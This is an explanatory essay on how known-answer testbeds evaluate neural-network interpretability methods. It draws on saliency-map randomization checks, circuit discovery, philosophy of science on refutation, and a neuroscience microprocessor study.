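# Known-answer testbeds for interpretability methods: what a failure refutes and what a pass shows

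## What interpretability methods claim and what a known-answer test is

An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained neural network and returns a claim about what the network computes, or about which of its parts and inputs matter. People use these methods to debug image classifiers and to look for hidden behaviour in language models. For almost every network in real use, nobody knows the correct answer, so nobody can check whether a method's output is right. Researchers therefore build known-answer testbeds, which are networks, datasets or functions set up so that the correct output is known in advance. It is hard to tell from a testbed result how well the method works elsewhere.

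### Networks and transformers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and passes them through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1, a constant of zero, and inputs 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and outputs 2. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

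Training sets a network's weights. It starts from random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds this direction from the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when each weight changes a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Every part of the finished network can be inspected, but no documentation explains what it learned.

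Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its basic job is to predict the next one. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this list twice. First come the attention heads, several of them side by side, which carry information from one token's position to another's. Then comes the MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron), a small block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Since heads and MLP layers only ever add to the stream, and leaving aside some rescaling, its content at the end is a sum:

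final stream = starting values for the token + what every head wrote + what every MLP layer wrote

This is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed to a prediction. The question would be much harder to answer in a network whose layers overwrote one another's output.

### Four kinds of claim

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. For an image, these scores form a saliency map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest method, which computes a gradient as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The gradient estimates how much the score for "wolf", for example, would change if a pixel changed slightly. The method keeps the largest effect among each pixel's red, green and blue values, ignoring sign. The paper also mentions a well-known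 classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A good saliency map for that classifier would highlight the snow, so a user would know not to trust the classifier on photos without snow.

Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. In small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, researchers found that two heads do this together. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. The second head, working at the final B, uses that information to find the position of C and raises the score of C as the next token.

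To find such a circuit, researchers commonly use activation patching. They run the network on the original sequence and again on a corrupted one, for example with the first B swapped for another letter so that the final B has no earlier match. Then they repeat the original run with one head's activations replaced by those from the corrupted run, and measure how far the score for C falls. If it falls a lot, they include the head in the circuit. Automated versions work backwards from the output and delete every connection whose replacement changes the score by less than a set threshold. The result is a diagram of a mechanism, which is a much stronger claim than a saliency map.

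**Feature extraction.** Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a pattern across many neurons). The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to approximate each activation *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of their strengths, most of them zero. Training penalizes both the gap between *h* and *Dz* and the use of too many directions. For activations of 1,000 numbers, a dictionary eight times as wide holds 8,000 directions, and one common setting allows only 32 to be active at a time. If a direction's strength is high wherever a text mentions the colour blue and close to zero elsewhere, researchers interpret it as the feature "blue".

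**Automated description.** A dictionary may hold millions of directions, too many for people to examine, so a language model receives the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and writes a sentence saying what they have in common. Given passages about navy uniforms, clear skies and sapphires, it might write "references to the colour blue". That sentence can fit all the strongest examples and still miss that the feature also responds, more weakly, to melancholy.

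### Why nobody can simply check

Checking an ordinary image classifier is trivial because people have already labelled the photographs. Interpretability has no such labels, and the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* says evaluation is so difficult because ground truth, the recorded correct answer, is generally lacking.

Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, describes the resulting dilemma in a post titled *The Ground Truth Problem*. A network's architecture and weights determine everything it does, so they are a perfectly precise account of it, but no human can make sense of them. The sentence "this model classifies cats" is easy to understand but explains almost nothing. Useful interpretations fall somewhere between the two. Suppose one method reports that a cat classifier uses ears and whiskers, and another reports eyes and tails. Both reports are easy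 to read, so readability can't settle which is closer to what the network does. Rumbelow argues that sanity checks can rule out obviously bad methods but give no guidance when two methods that pass them disagree. The remaining option, which is widely used, is to ask which report seems sensible, and Rumbelow thinks this is a terrible idea.

A picture with the cat's ears highlighted looks right because people recognise cats by their ears, but that is not evidence that the network does. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem in newer work. They complain that evaluations give more attention to how understandable an explanation is than to whether it matches the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations.

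*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that an interpretability method can give a positive result on a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an early transformer language model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property off the activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and it reached nontrivial accuracy. A random network still passes along information about which words went in, and words carry sentiment, so the probe's output was not exactly false. But it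 would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to process sentiment.

Researchers can try to settle such questions by experimenting on the real network. They can delete whatever the method singled out and see whether the output changes, and patching is an experiment of this kind. Such experiments probably give the best evidence available when the right answer isn't known, but they have problems. Removing pixels damages the image, and Wang and colleagues point out that a drop in the prediction may then come from the damage rather than from the loss of important evidence. Other components inside the network sometimes make up for a deleted one (the hydra effect), so a part that normally contributes to the output can look dispensable. Barez and colleagues also report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, which leaves open what the rest of the network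 was doing.

Researchers may still disagree about how a small network works after studying it at length. Barez and colleagues describe the case of networks trained on group operations, a family of simple algebraic tasks. In 2023 one team explained the learned algorithm in terms of representation theory. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, based on different algebraic objects called cosets. In 2025 a third team found both explanations incomplete and offered a framework that included both. These were careful analyses of toy systems, so we should not expect a quick look at a large language model to do better.

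### Tests with a known answer

Rumbelow proposed starting with something small enough to understand completely and using it as the benchmark. Saliency methods that work on any model can be tested on plain summation instead of a network. When a function adds up its inputs, each input's contribution is its own value. For inputs 3 and 4, the output is 7 and the correct scores are 3 and 4. Any other scores are wrong, and the tester can see exactly where the error is.

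The plain gradient returns 1 and 1, because raising either input by a little raises the sum by the same amount, so it fails the test. But 1 and 1 correctly measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common variant, gives 3 and 4 and passes. Whether the plain gradient is wrong depends on what a saliency score is supposed to mean.

Wang and colleagues explain why this problem is general. A method must turn one prediction into a score for each of many inputs, so infinitely many sets of scores are possible without further requirements. One common requirement is that the scores add up to the output. For a function that adds inputs of 3 and 4, this rules out scores of 1 and 1 but allows 7 and 0. A second requirement is that an input must score zero if the function ignores it and must not score zero if it affects the output. This rules out 7 and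 0 but allows 5 and 2. A third is that if a function is the sum of two simpler functions, its scores must be the sums of theirs. Together, the three requirements allow only 3 and 4, because the function is the sum of one part that depends only on the first input and another that depends only on the second. The second input must score zero in the first part, so the first input gets all of the 3. Likewise, the second input gets all of the 4. If the function multiplies its inputs instead, it no longer splits this way, and the requirements don't settle how the inputs should share the credit for 12. Real networks contain many such interactions.

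Researchers have since built known answers for all four kinds of method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses testing on handcrafted networks, compiler-written networks and networks whose function is known. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses synthetic images to control how complicated the network's reasoning has to be. The models in *Pando* (2026) learn a known decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, and a method earns credit only if it helps predict the model's behavior on new inputs better than plain questioning would. The table lists the main families.

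| Testbed family | What researchers know | How they come to know it | Methods it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula in place of a network | What each input contributes | They work it out by arithmetic | Attribution |
| Randomized network | That the network has learned nothing | They replace the trained weights with random ones | Attribution; also probes, SAEs and circuit discovery |
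| Planted evidence | Which part of an image or text decides the label | They build the data so that the planted part predicts the label, then train a network on it | Attribution |
| Compiled transformer | The program, and which component runs each step | A compiler writes the weights from a human-readable program | Circuit discovery |
| Very small network | Every candidate circuit that reproduces the behaviour | They try all the candidates | Circuit discovery |
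| Known function in place of a neuron | Which inputs it responds to | They write the function themselves | Automated description |
| Synthetic features | The directions that make up each activation | They generate the activations by adding up directions of their own choosing | SAEs |
| Language model with a hidden rule | The rule | They train the model to follow it | Any method an auditor might use |

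The knowledge in the third column is much firmer in some rows than in others. When a compiler writes every weight, the researchers know the mechanism. When they train a network on images with planted evidence, they know that the evidence helps with the task, and they infer that the network learned to use it. That inference is usually right, but a trained network can find some other cue that nobody noticed, and a method that correctly reported that cue would be scored as a failure. A more basic question, which Barez and colleagues count among the open problems, is whether explanations of a network have one objective ground truth at all.

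The testbeds in the firm rows have a different weakness. A sum of two numbers, or a transformer written by a compiler, is unlike anything people deploy, and real networks may be complicated in ways that toy examples are not.

If a method fails one of these tests, an engineer who planned to use it on a real network could reasonably drop it. The engineer could also object that the test required something the job doesn't, that the recorded answer was wrong or only one of several right ones, that the scoring was unfair, or that whatever caused the failure doesn't occur in real networks. When are these objections justified? And if the method passes on a network built to be understood, how much more reason does the engineer have to believe its results on a network that nobody understands?

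## Why a failed test tells more than a passed one

An engineer who drops a method after a failed test is making the argument from failure, that nobody should trust the method for its intended use because it gave a wrong answer on the testbed. This conclusion depends on five more premises, any of which can be false.

1. Relevance: the test requires something that the method must do to serve its intended use. This is false if a tester marks the plain gradient wrong on a sum, when the user only wanted to know how sensitive the output is to each input.
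2. Correct answer: the recorded ground truth is what the testbed's network really computes. This is false if a network that was supposed to look for a planted stripe learned to look for the faint blur around it.
3. Unique answer: no different answer is equally right. This is false if either of two attention heads can do the job alone and the recorded circuit contains only one of them.
4. Fair scoring: the score falls only when the method's output is wrong. This is false if the answer key says "blue", the method says "navy, azure and sky colours", and the scorer counts matching words.
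5. Carry-over: what made the method fail is also present in the networks that people want to use it on. This is false if the method broke down because most weights in a hand-written network are exactly zero, which hardly ever happens in a trained one.

A failure that meets all five conditions is decisive evidence against the method. If the failure comes from some peculiarity of the testbed, it is a testbed artifact and doesn't count against the method.

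To check carry-over, we only need to know whether real networks share the cause of the failure, even if we don't know what they compute. Suppose a circuit-finding method deletes heads one at a time and therefore misses a pair that can stand in for each other. Real networks show this hydra effect too, so the failure carries over, even if the testbed is unrealistic in every other way.

### What a pass would have to establish

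After a pass, the engineer might argue that because the method gave the right answer on the testbed, it can be trusted on a real network. This holds only if the method keeps working across every difference between the two. A compiled transformer might have four layers and one head for each step of its program. A deployed language model has far more heads, some of them doing several jobs, and its weights come from training on a large part of the internet. Any of these differences might break the method, and nobody knows all the ways in which real networks differ from toy ones. Showing that every difference is harmless is harder than tracing the cause of one failure into the real network.

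A method must also be unable to pass the test without doing what the test is meant to measure. If the planted object is always in the middle of the picture, a method that always highlights the middle gets a perfect score without using the network. Random noise passes the model randomization test, which checks whether a method's output changes when random weights replace the trained ones.

### Popper, Duhem and the bundle of assumptions

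Philosophers of science have long treated refutation and confirmation differently. The best-known argument for doing so is Karl Popper's, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim. The refutation is deductive, because if a theory implies an observation that doesn't occur, the theory is false. Successful predictions don't prove a theory true in the same way. Popper says a theory that survives severe tests has "proved its mettle", but the next test may still overthrow it.

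This doesn't fit interpretability methods neatly, because hardly anyone claims that a method is right about all networks, and a claim like "this method usually finds the important heads" survives one counterexample. A testbed failure contradicts the prediction that if the method works on the networks people care about, it will get this testbed right. The five conditions are the reasons for believing that prediction.

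Popper also required that a scientific claim be open to refutation. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" can't fail, so it doesn't count as an empirical statement. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt complained that much work on neural networks came close to this, because researchers relied on appealing pictures and intuition without stating what result would have proved them wrong. One of their examples is the claim that neurons which respond to one particular feature are "the foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could contradict that, because "foundation" is too vague. They then refine the claim in steps, into versions that predict different results. If such neurons are necessary for accuracy, deleting the ones that respond to curves should make the network worse at recognising round objects, and deleting the most selective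 neurons should do the most damage. If the network instead relies on patterns spread over many neurons, erasing the curve pattern should do more damage than deleting single neurons.

Morcos and Leavitt also ask researchers to separate what comes from the method from what comes from the network. Gradient-based saliency maps, for instance, tend to emphasise edges whatever the network is doing.

Some researchers had held that a saliency method must produce the same map for two networks that have different weights but give the same output for every image in a dataset. Morcos and Leavitt reply that this depends on the user. Someone who cares only about inputs and outputs should want identical maps, but someone comparing the inner layers should want to see the difference, so a test for identical maps is relevant only to the first user.

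The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised the standard objection to simple refutation before Popper did. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a work published in 1906, he pointed out that no hypothesis makes a prediction on its own. One of his examples concerns polarized light, which vibrates in a single direction. Franz Neumann held that this direction is parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the brightness of light is measured by the average kinetic energy of its vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with Wiener's result if brightness is measured by the average potential energy instead. According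 to Duhem, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a problem from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, admits that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". A theory's defenders can always call the results unreliable, or say that the discrepancy will disappear once people understand more, and defenders of Newton made both replies to Einstein. Popper's answer is a rule that scientists should not use such replies to protect a theory from refutation.

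For a testbed, the five conditions are Duhem's group of assumptions, so a defender of a method that fails can blame any of them instead of the method. That is legitimate if the defender accepts some check that could go against him. For example, if he thinks the scoring was unfair, he can score the outputs by hand and see whether the result improves. But if he praised the testbed when his method passed an earlier version and found fault with it only after a failure, he is breaking Popper's rule.

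Testbed builders are also better off than Duhem's physicist because they made the system and can often inspect its parts, as a watchmaker can. They can read the program off a compiled transformer's weights to confirm the recorded answer, search for rival circuits that work equally well, or run a positive control, a reference method known to be able to solve the testbed. These checks don't settle whether the failure carries over beyond the testbed, but they leave a defender of the method far fewer ways to explain the failure away.

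### Would the test have caught the fault?

In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) begins with a minimal rule for judging a pass: if a procedure was practically guaranteed to produce agreement with a claim, the agreement is no evidence for the claim. Her example is a Duke University model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given tumour. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it between 2007 and 2010. The model's developers had apparently checked it on samples held back from training, but a student reported that they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept training and test data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

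A method can pass a known-answer test because the researcher used the answer to choose its settings. For example, a researcher who already knows the right circuit can try twenty deletion thresholds and report the one that finds it. Users studying a real network don't know the circuit, so they can't choose the threshold this way, and the reported result gives little idea of what they would get. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one group of testbeds and report the score on another.

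Under the fuller requirement in Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have fared worse in the test if it were false. So a pass supports "this method works" only to the extent that a method that doesn't work would probably have failed. Mayo applies the same standard to rejections, so on this account a failure is not automatically stronger evidence than a pass. It supports "this method doesn't work" only if a working method would probably have passed.

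Her warning about comparing two hypotheses also applies here. Suppose 30% of the swans in a sample are white. The hypothesis that 90% of all swans are white fits the sample far better than the hypothesis that all of them are black, but it still describes swans poorly. Similarly, a saliency method can easily beat random scores and still be no good.

### The same reasoning with numbers

A small calculation shows how much a pass and a failure should each change the engineer's mind. All the figures in it are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the method works on real networks, let *a* be the chance that a working method passes, and let *b* be the chance that a bad one passes. Bayes' rule gives:

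probability that the method works, after a pass = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

After a failure the same formula applies with 1 − *a* in place of *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *b*.

If 100 out of 200 methods work (*p* = 0.5), and 90% of the working methods and 60% of the bad ones pass an easy testbed, then 150 methods pass. Of those, 90 work, so a pass raises the probability that a method works from 0.5 to 0.6. Of the 50 that fail, only 10 work, so a failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, three times as large a change. The table adds two other testbeds.

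| Testbed | Working methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Unfair to good methods | 50% | 40% | about 0.56 | about 0.45 |
| Severe | 90% | 5% | about 0.95 | about 0.10 |

Violations of the five conditions make a testbed unfair. If the recorded answer is wrong, or the scorer penalises correct outputs, many working methods fail, so a failure hardly distinguishes them from bad ones. The engineer's confidence that the method works ends up at 0.45, close to where it began.

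On the severe testbed, a pass moves the estimate slightly more than a failure does. The estimate before the test must equal the average of the two possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is, so the rarer result always moves the estimate further. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass only on testbeds that most methods pass. The easy testbed is one of these, since 75% of methods pass it. On a very hard testbed, which 40% of working methods and 2% of bad ones pass, a pass raises the estimate to about 0.95, while a failure lowers it only to about 0.38.

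Most known-answer testbeds are probably easy in this sense. A "bad" method here is one that doesn't work on real networks, which includes methods that solve a toy problem correctly but fail on anything larger. Such methods pass small testbeds, which keeps *b* high.

Passing many easy tests helps, but slowly. Passing three easy testbeds would raise the probability that a method is good from 0.5 to about 0.77, and one failure after that would lower it to about 0.46. Even this gain assumes that a bad method's chance of passing one testbed doesn't depend on whether it passed the others. If all the testbeds are small transformers with tidy circuits, the third pass raises the probability much less than the first.

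Mayo would not accept these probabilities as a measure of severity. For her, severity describes how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. She also objects that Bayesian tests comparing two hypotheses give the same answer whether or not somebody searched for a favorable result. The calculation has that weakness unless *b* accounts for the search. If a researcher tried twenty thresholds, *b* must be the chance that a bad method passes at one or more of them, which may be much higher than the chance that it passes at a threshold fixed beforehand.

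### The easy-case argument

People often defend toy testbeds more directly, by arguing that a method that can't handle a simplified version of the real problem can't handle the real problem either. Kim and colleagues make this argument about saliency methods on synthetic images, and *Pando* makes it about language models with a hidden decision tree.

The argument tacitly assumes that the testbed is easier in every respect that matters to the method. But a simpler case can be harder if it lacks something the method depends on. On a bad telephone line, people may mishear a single word yet understand it in a sentence, because the words around it help. Similarly, a method that learns from statistical patterns may need more varied inputs than a toy network with a vocabulary of ten tokens can supply. A method that assumes each component does a small part of the computation may go wrong on a network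 in which one head does all of it.

When a testbed is easier than a real model in some respects and harder in others, the engineer has to ask which of them caused the failure. Calling the testbed "simple" doesn't answer that, so the engineer can't assume that a method that failed on it would also fail on a real model.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A well-known easy-case argument comes from neuroscience, where researchers also lack known answers to check their methods against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record every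 transistor. They treated the start of three video games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording first disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one. Transistors form simple parts such as adders, which any program can use, so a game's failure shows that it needed the missing part, not that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

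They then looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as researchers look for neurons tuned to a visual property. A few followed it closely, but none of the five they displayed is directly related to that brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms resembling those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical technique for finding which region influences which, got some connections right, such as the influence of the registers, where the chip holds numbers, on the accumulator, where it collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. For Donkey Kong, it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

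Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The matches were real, but they did little to explain how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording then argue that if the methods can't deal with a simple processor, there is little reason to expect them to work on a brain. They consider the processor easier because it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neurons, it behaves the same way every time, it is far smaller, and the experimenter can observe and change anything in it.

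A neuroscientist can object that the chip violates assumptions that hold for brains. Brains have a good deal of redundancy and can sometimes reassign the work of a damaged area, while the chip often stops working when one transistor fails. A typical neuron also has at least thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, so a single neuron may do enough to be worth studying on its own. In the worm *C. elegans*, removing one neuron can visibly change behaviour. Jonas and Kording grant many such differences and write that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. They also concede that studying how single units are tuned is arguably more justified in the brain, whose areas may be more strongly modular, though they suspect this modularity is partly an illusion. They reply that brains share many of the chip's awkward features, including parts that switch roles,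 rhythms that may act as clocks, and functions that are only roughly localised.

The objection does defeat the general claim that the chip is easier to study than a brain, since the chip is smaller, less noisy and more accessible but perhaps harder in other ways. But two of the failures still stand, because Jonas and Kording can identify their causes and similar causes exist in brains. Disabling transistors misled because no game isolates a single computation, and hardly any animal behaviour does either. The transistors' tuning to brightness misled because brightness probably varied with the stage of the game, and a neuron's activity can follow a property for similarly indirect reasons.

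Some of the others are less clear. The six patterns came from the first moments of three games, and Jonas and Kording note that much of what the chip can do never shows up in such a narrow sample. The compression could also find only linear relations, while transistors, like neurons, are strongly nonlinear. The linear limit also applies to the brain, but the narrow sample may not, since an experimenter could record an animal doing many more things. Jonas and Kording judged each result by whether it led to the kind of understanding that an electrical engineering student has, and they set no numerical standard. If a lesion study is taken to show only that the game won't start without a given transistor, its result was correct. They also ran no positive control to show that some method could recover the chip's organisation from the same recordings, so some of the failures may come from the recordings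 themselves.

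## Randomizing a network to test saliency maps

Jonas and Kording could test their methods only because engineers understand the microprocessor completely, but saliency methods can be tested with much less knowledge. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps that a method produces for a trained image classifier with the maps it produces after the classifier's weights are replaced with random numbers. They did not know the correct map for either network, but they knew that only the trained one had learned to recognise objects. A method that shows what a network has learned should therefore give different maps for the two. Some popular methods gave nearly identical maps.

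### The methods and their formulas

In the table, *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *S* is the network's score for the class the user wants explained, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

| Method | Map | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | How much the score responds to a small change in each pixel |
| Gradient times input | x ⊙ ∂S/∂x | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value |
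| Integrated gradients | (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα | The average gradient on the straight path from a baseline image x̄ to x, multiplied by the difference between them |
| SmoothGrad | (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ) | Another method's map E, averaged over N copies of the image with random noise gᵢ added |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but with Rˡ = 1[fˡ > 0] · 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹ at each ReLU | The gradient with every negative signal dropped on the way back |
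| GradCAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ | A coarse map of where the last convolutional layer supports the class |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM ⊙ guided backpropagation | The coarse map multiplied by the fine one |

The plain gradient can be zero for a pixel that the score depends on, and integrated gradients addresses this. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value until the pixel reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At a pixel value of 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although the score would drop to 0 if the pixel did. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5 and the pixel's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole score.

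Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation. In the ordinary calculation, a signal travels backwards from the output, and a ReLU that was off for this image (*f* = 0 in the formula) blocks it. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal, *R*, wherever it is negative. If signals of 3 and −2 arrive at two active ReLUs, the ordinary calculation passes on both, and guided backpropagation passes on only the 3. The maps look much cleaner, but they no longer show the gradient.

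GradCAM relies on convolutional layers, which most image networks have. These layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and compute how strongly each filter responds at each place. GradCAM takes the responses from the last convolutional layer (Aᵏ for filter *k*), weights each filter's responses by their average gradient over the *Z* places, adds them up and keeps only the positive values.

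### Rejecting a method by its invariances

Adebayo and colleagues say a method is invariant to a change in the network or the data if the change leaves the method's output the same. Every method has some invariances, and some are harmless. Adding a constant to the score, for instance, doesn't change the gradient. But they argue that users can safely reject a method if one of its invariances conflicts with their task. Their example is a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations match those for a network trained on the real diagnoses, they explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

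Because there is no recorded map that might be wrong, this argument depends almost entirely on the relevance condition, which here is the claim that the user's task requires the map to vary with the weights. That claim is hard to deny for debugging, because two networks with the same architecture differ only in their weights, and the bug has to be in them. Carry-over is also easier to establish than with a toy testbed, since the experimenter can randomize the same network that people want explained.

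The plain gradient meets the requirement in a linear model. If *f* = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the map. For example, replacing weights of 2 and −1 with random weights of 0.3 and 0.8 changes the map from (2, −1) to (0.3, 0.8).

The result is less clear-cut for gradient times input, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). For an input of (5, 0), the map is (10, 0) with the first weights and (1.5, 0) with the second. But Adebayo and colleagues rescaled maps to lie between −1 and 1 before drawing them, and dividing each map by its largest absolute value turns both into (1, 0). If the random w₁ were −0.3, the rescaled map would be (−1, 0), which would still look the same in a picture that ignores signs.

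### Three ways to randomize

In the first design, cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of the layer nearest the output, then those of the next layer too, and so on down to the input. They did this in 17 stages to Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and drew a new map at each stage. In the second design, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They also used smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

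The third design randomizes the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained new networks until these matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks on the same test images.

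They used several measures of how similar two maps were. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the rankings, giving 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures, and a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which record edge directions in each patch. To check that high values were meaningful, they compared saliency maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and every measure was close to zero.

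### Which maps changed

The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, no matter how many layers were random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was also virtually indistinguishable from that of a random network.

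For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes signs. After several stages of randomization, the bird is still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation without signs stays high. With signs, the correlation falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. The randomized network's map therefore marks much the same pixels as important, but whether each one counts for or against the class is arbitrary.

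*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows that multiplying gradients by the input image can make saliency maps look alike even when the gradients are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by two unrelated lists of random numbers, standing in for two gradients, and the products still resembled each other because the image dominated them. The effect is especially strong on MNIST, whose digits sit on a background of zeros, because the product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the gradient is.

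When the network was trained on shuffled labels, its gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, and its GradCAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation maps changed this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients maps of such a network for legitimate ones.

These verdicts are less clear-cut than "pass" and "fail" suggest, because nobody decided beforehand how much a map had to change. On Inception v3, GradCAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals by SSIM as guided backpropagation's did, so GradCAM's pass depends on looking at the maps or using another measure.

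The guided GradCAM result is also odd because one of the method's two factors, GradCAM, changes under randomization, so the product should change too. Perhaps GradCAM is so coarse that it only brightens or dims whole regions and leaves the fine lines in place. But in the paper's published reviews (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer noticed that the guided GradCAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel. They even had nonzero values in a corner where GradCAM was zero, and the reviewer suspected a mistake in the code. The reviewer saw a draft that Adebayo and colleagues later revised, so this doesn't show that the published result is wrong. Still, a method can fail a test because of a mistake in its code.

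### Edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An outline of a bird looks right for the same reason as a cat with its ears highlighted, so a viewer can easily mistake it for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues traced this resemblance in a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter *w* over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

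∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with *k* and *l* running from −1 to 1,

where each *a* is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. So the gradient depends on the image only through the on-off pattern of the nine ReLUs around the pixel. In a uniform region the pattern is the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. If all nine are on, it is the sum of the nine weights, and if all are off, it is zero. At an edge some ReLUs are on and others off, so the value changes and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too, because it comes from the sliding filter and the ReLU.

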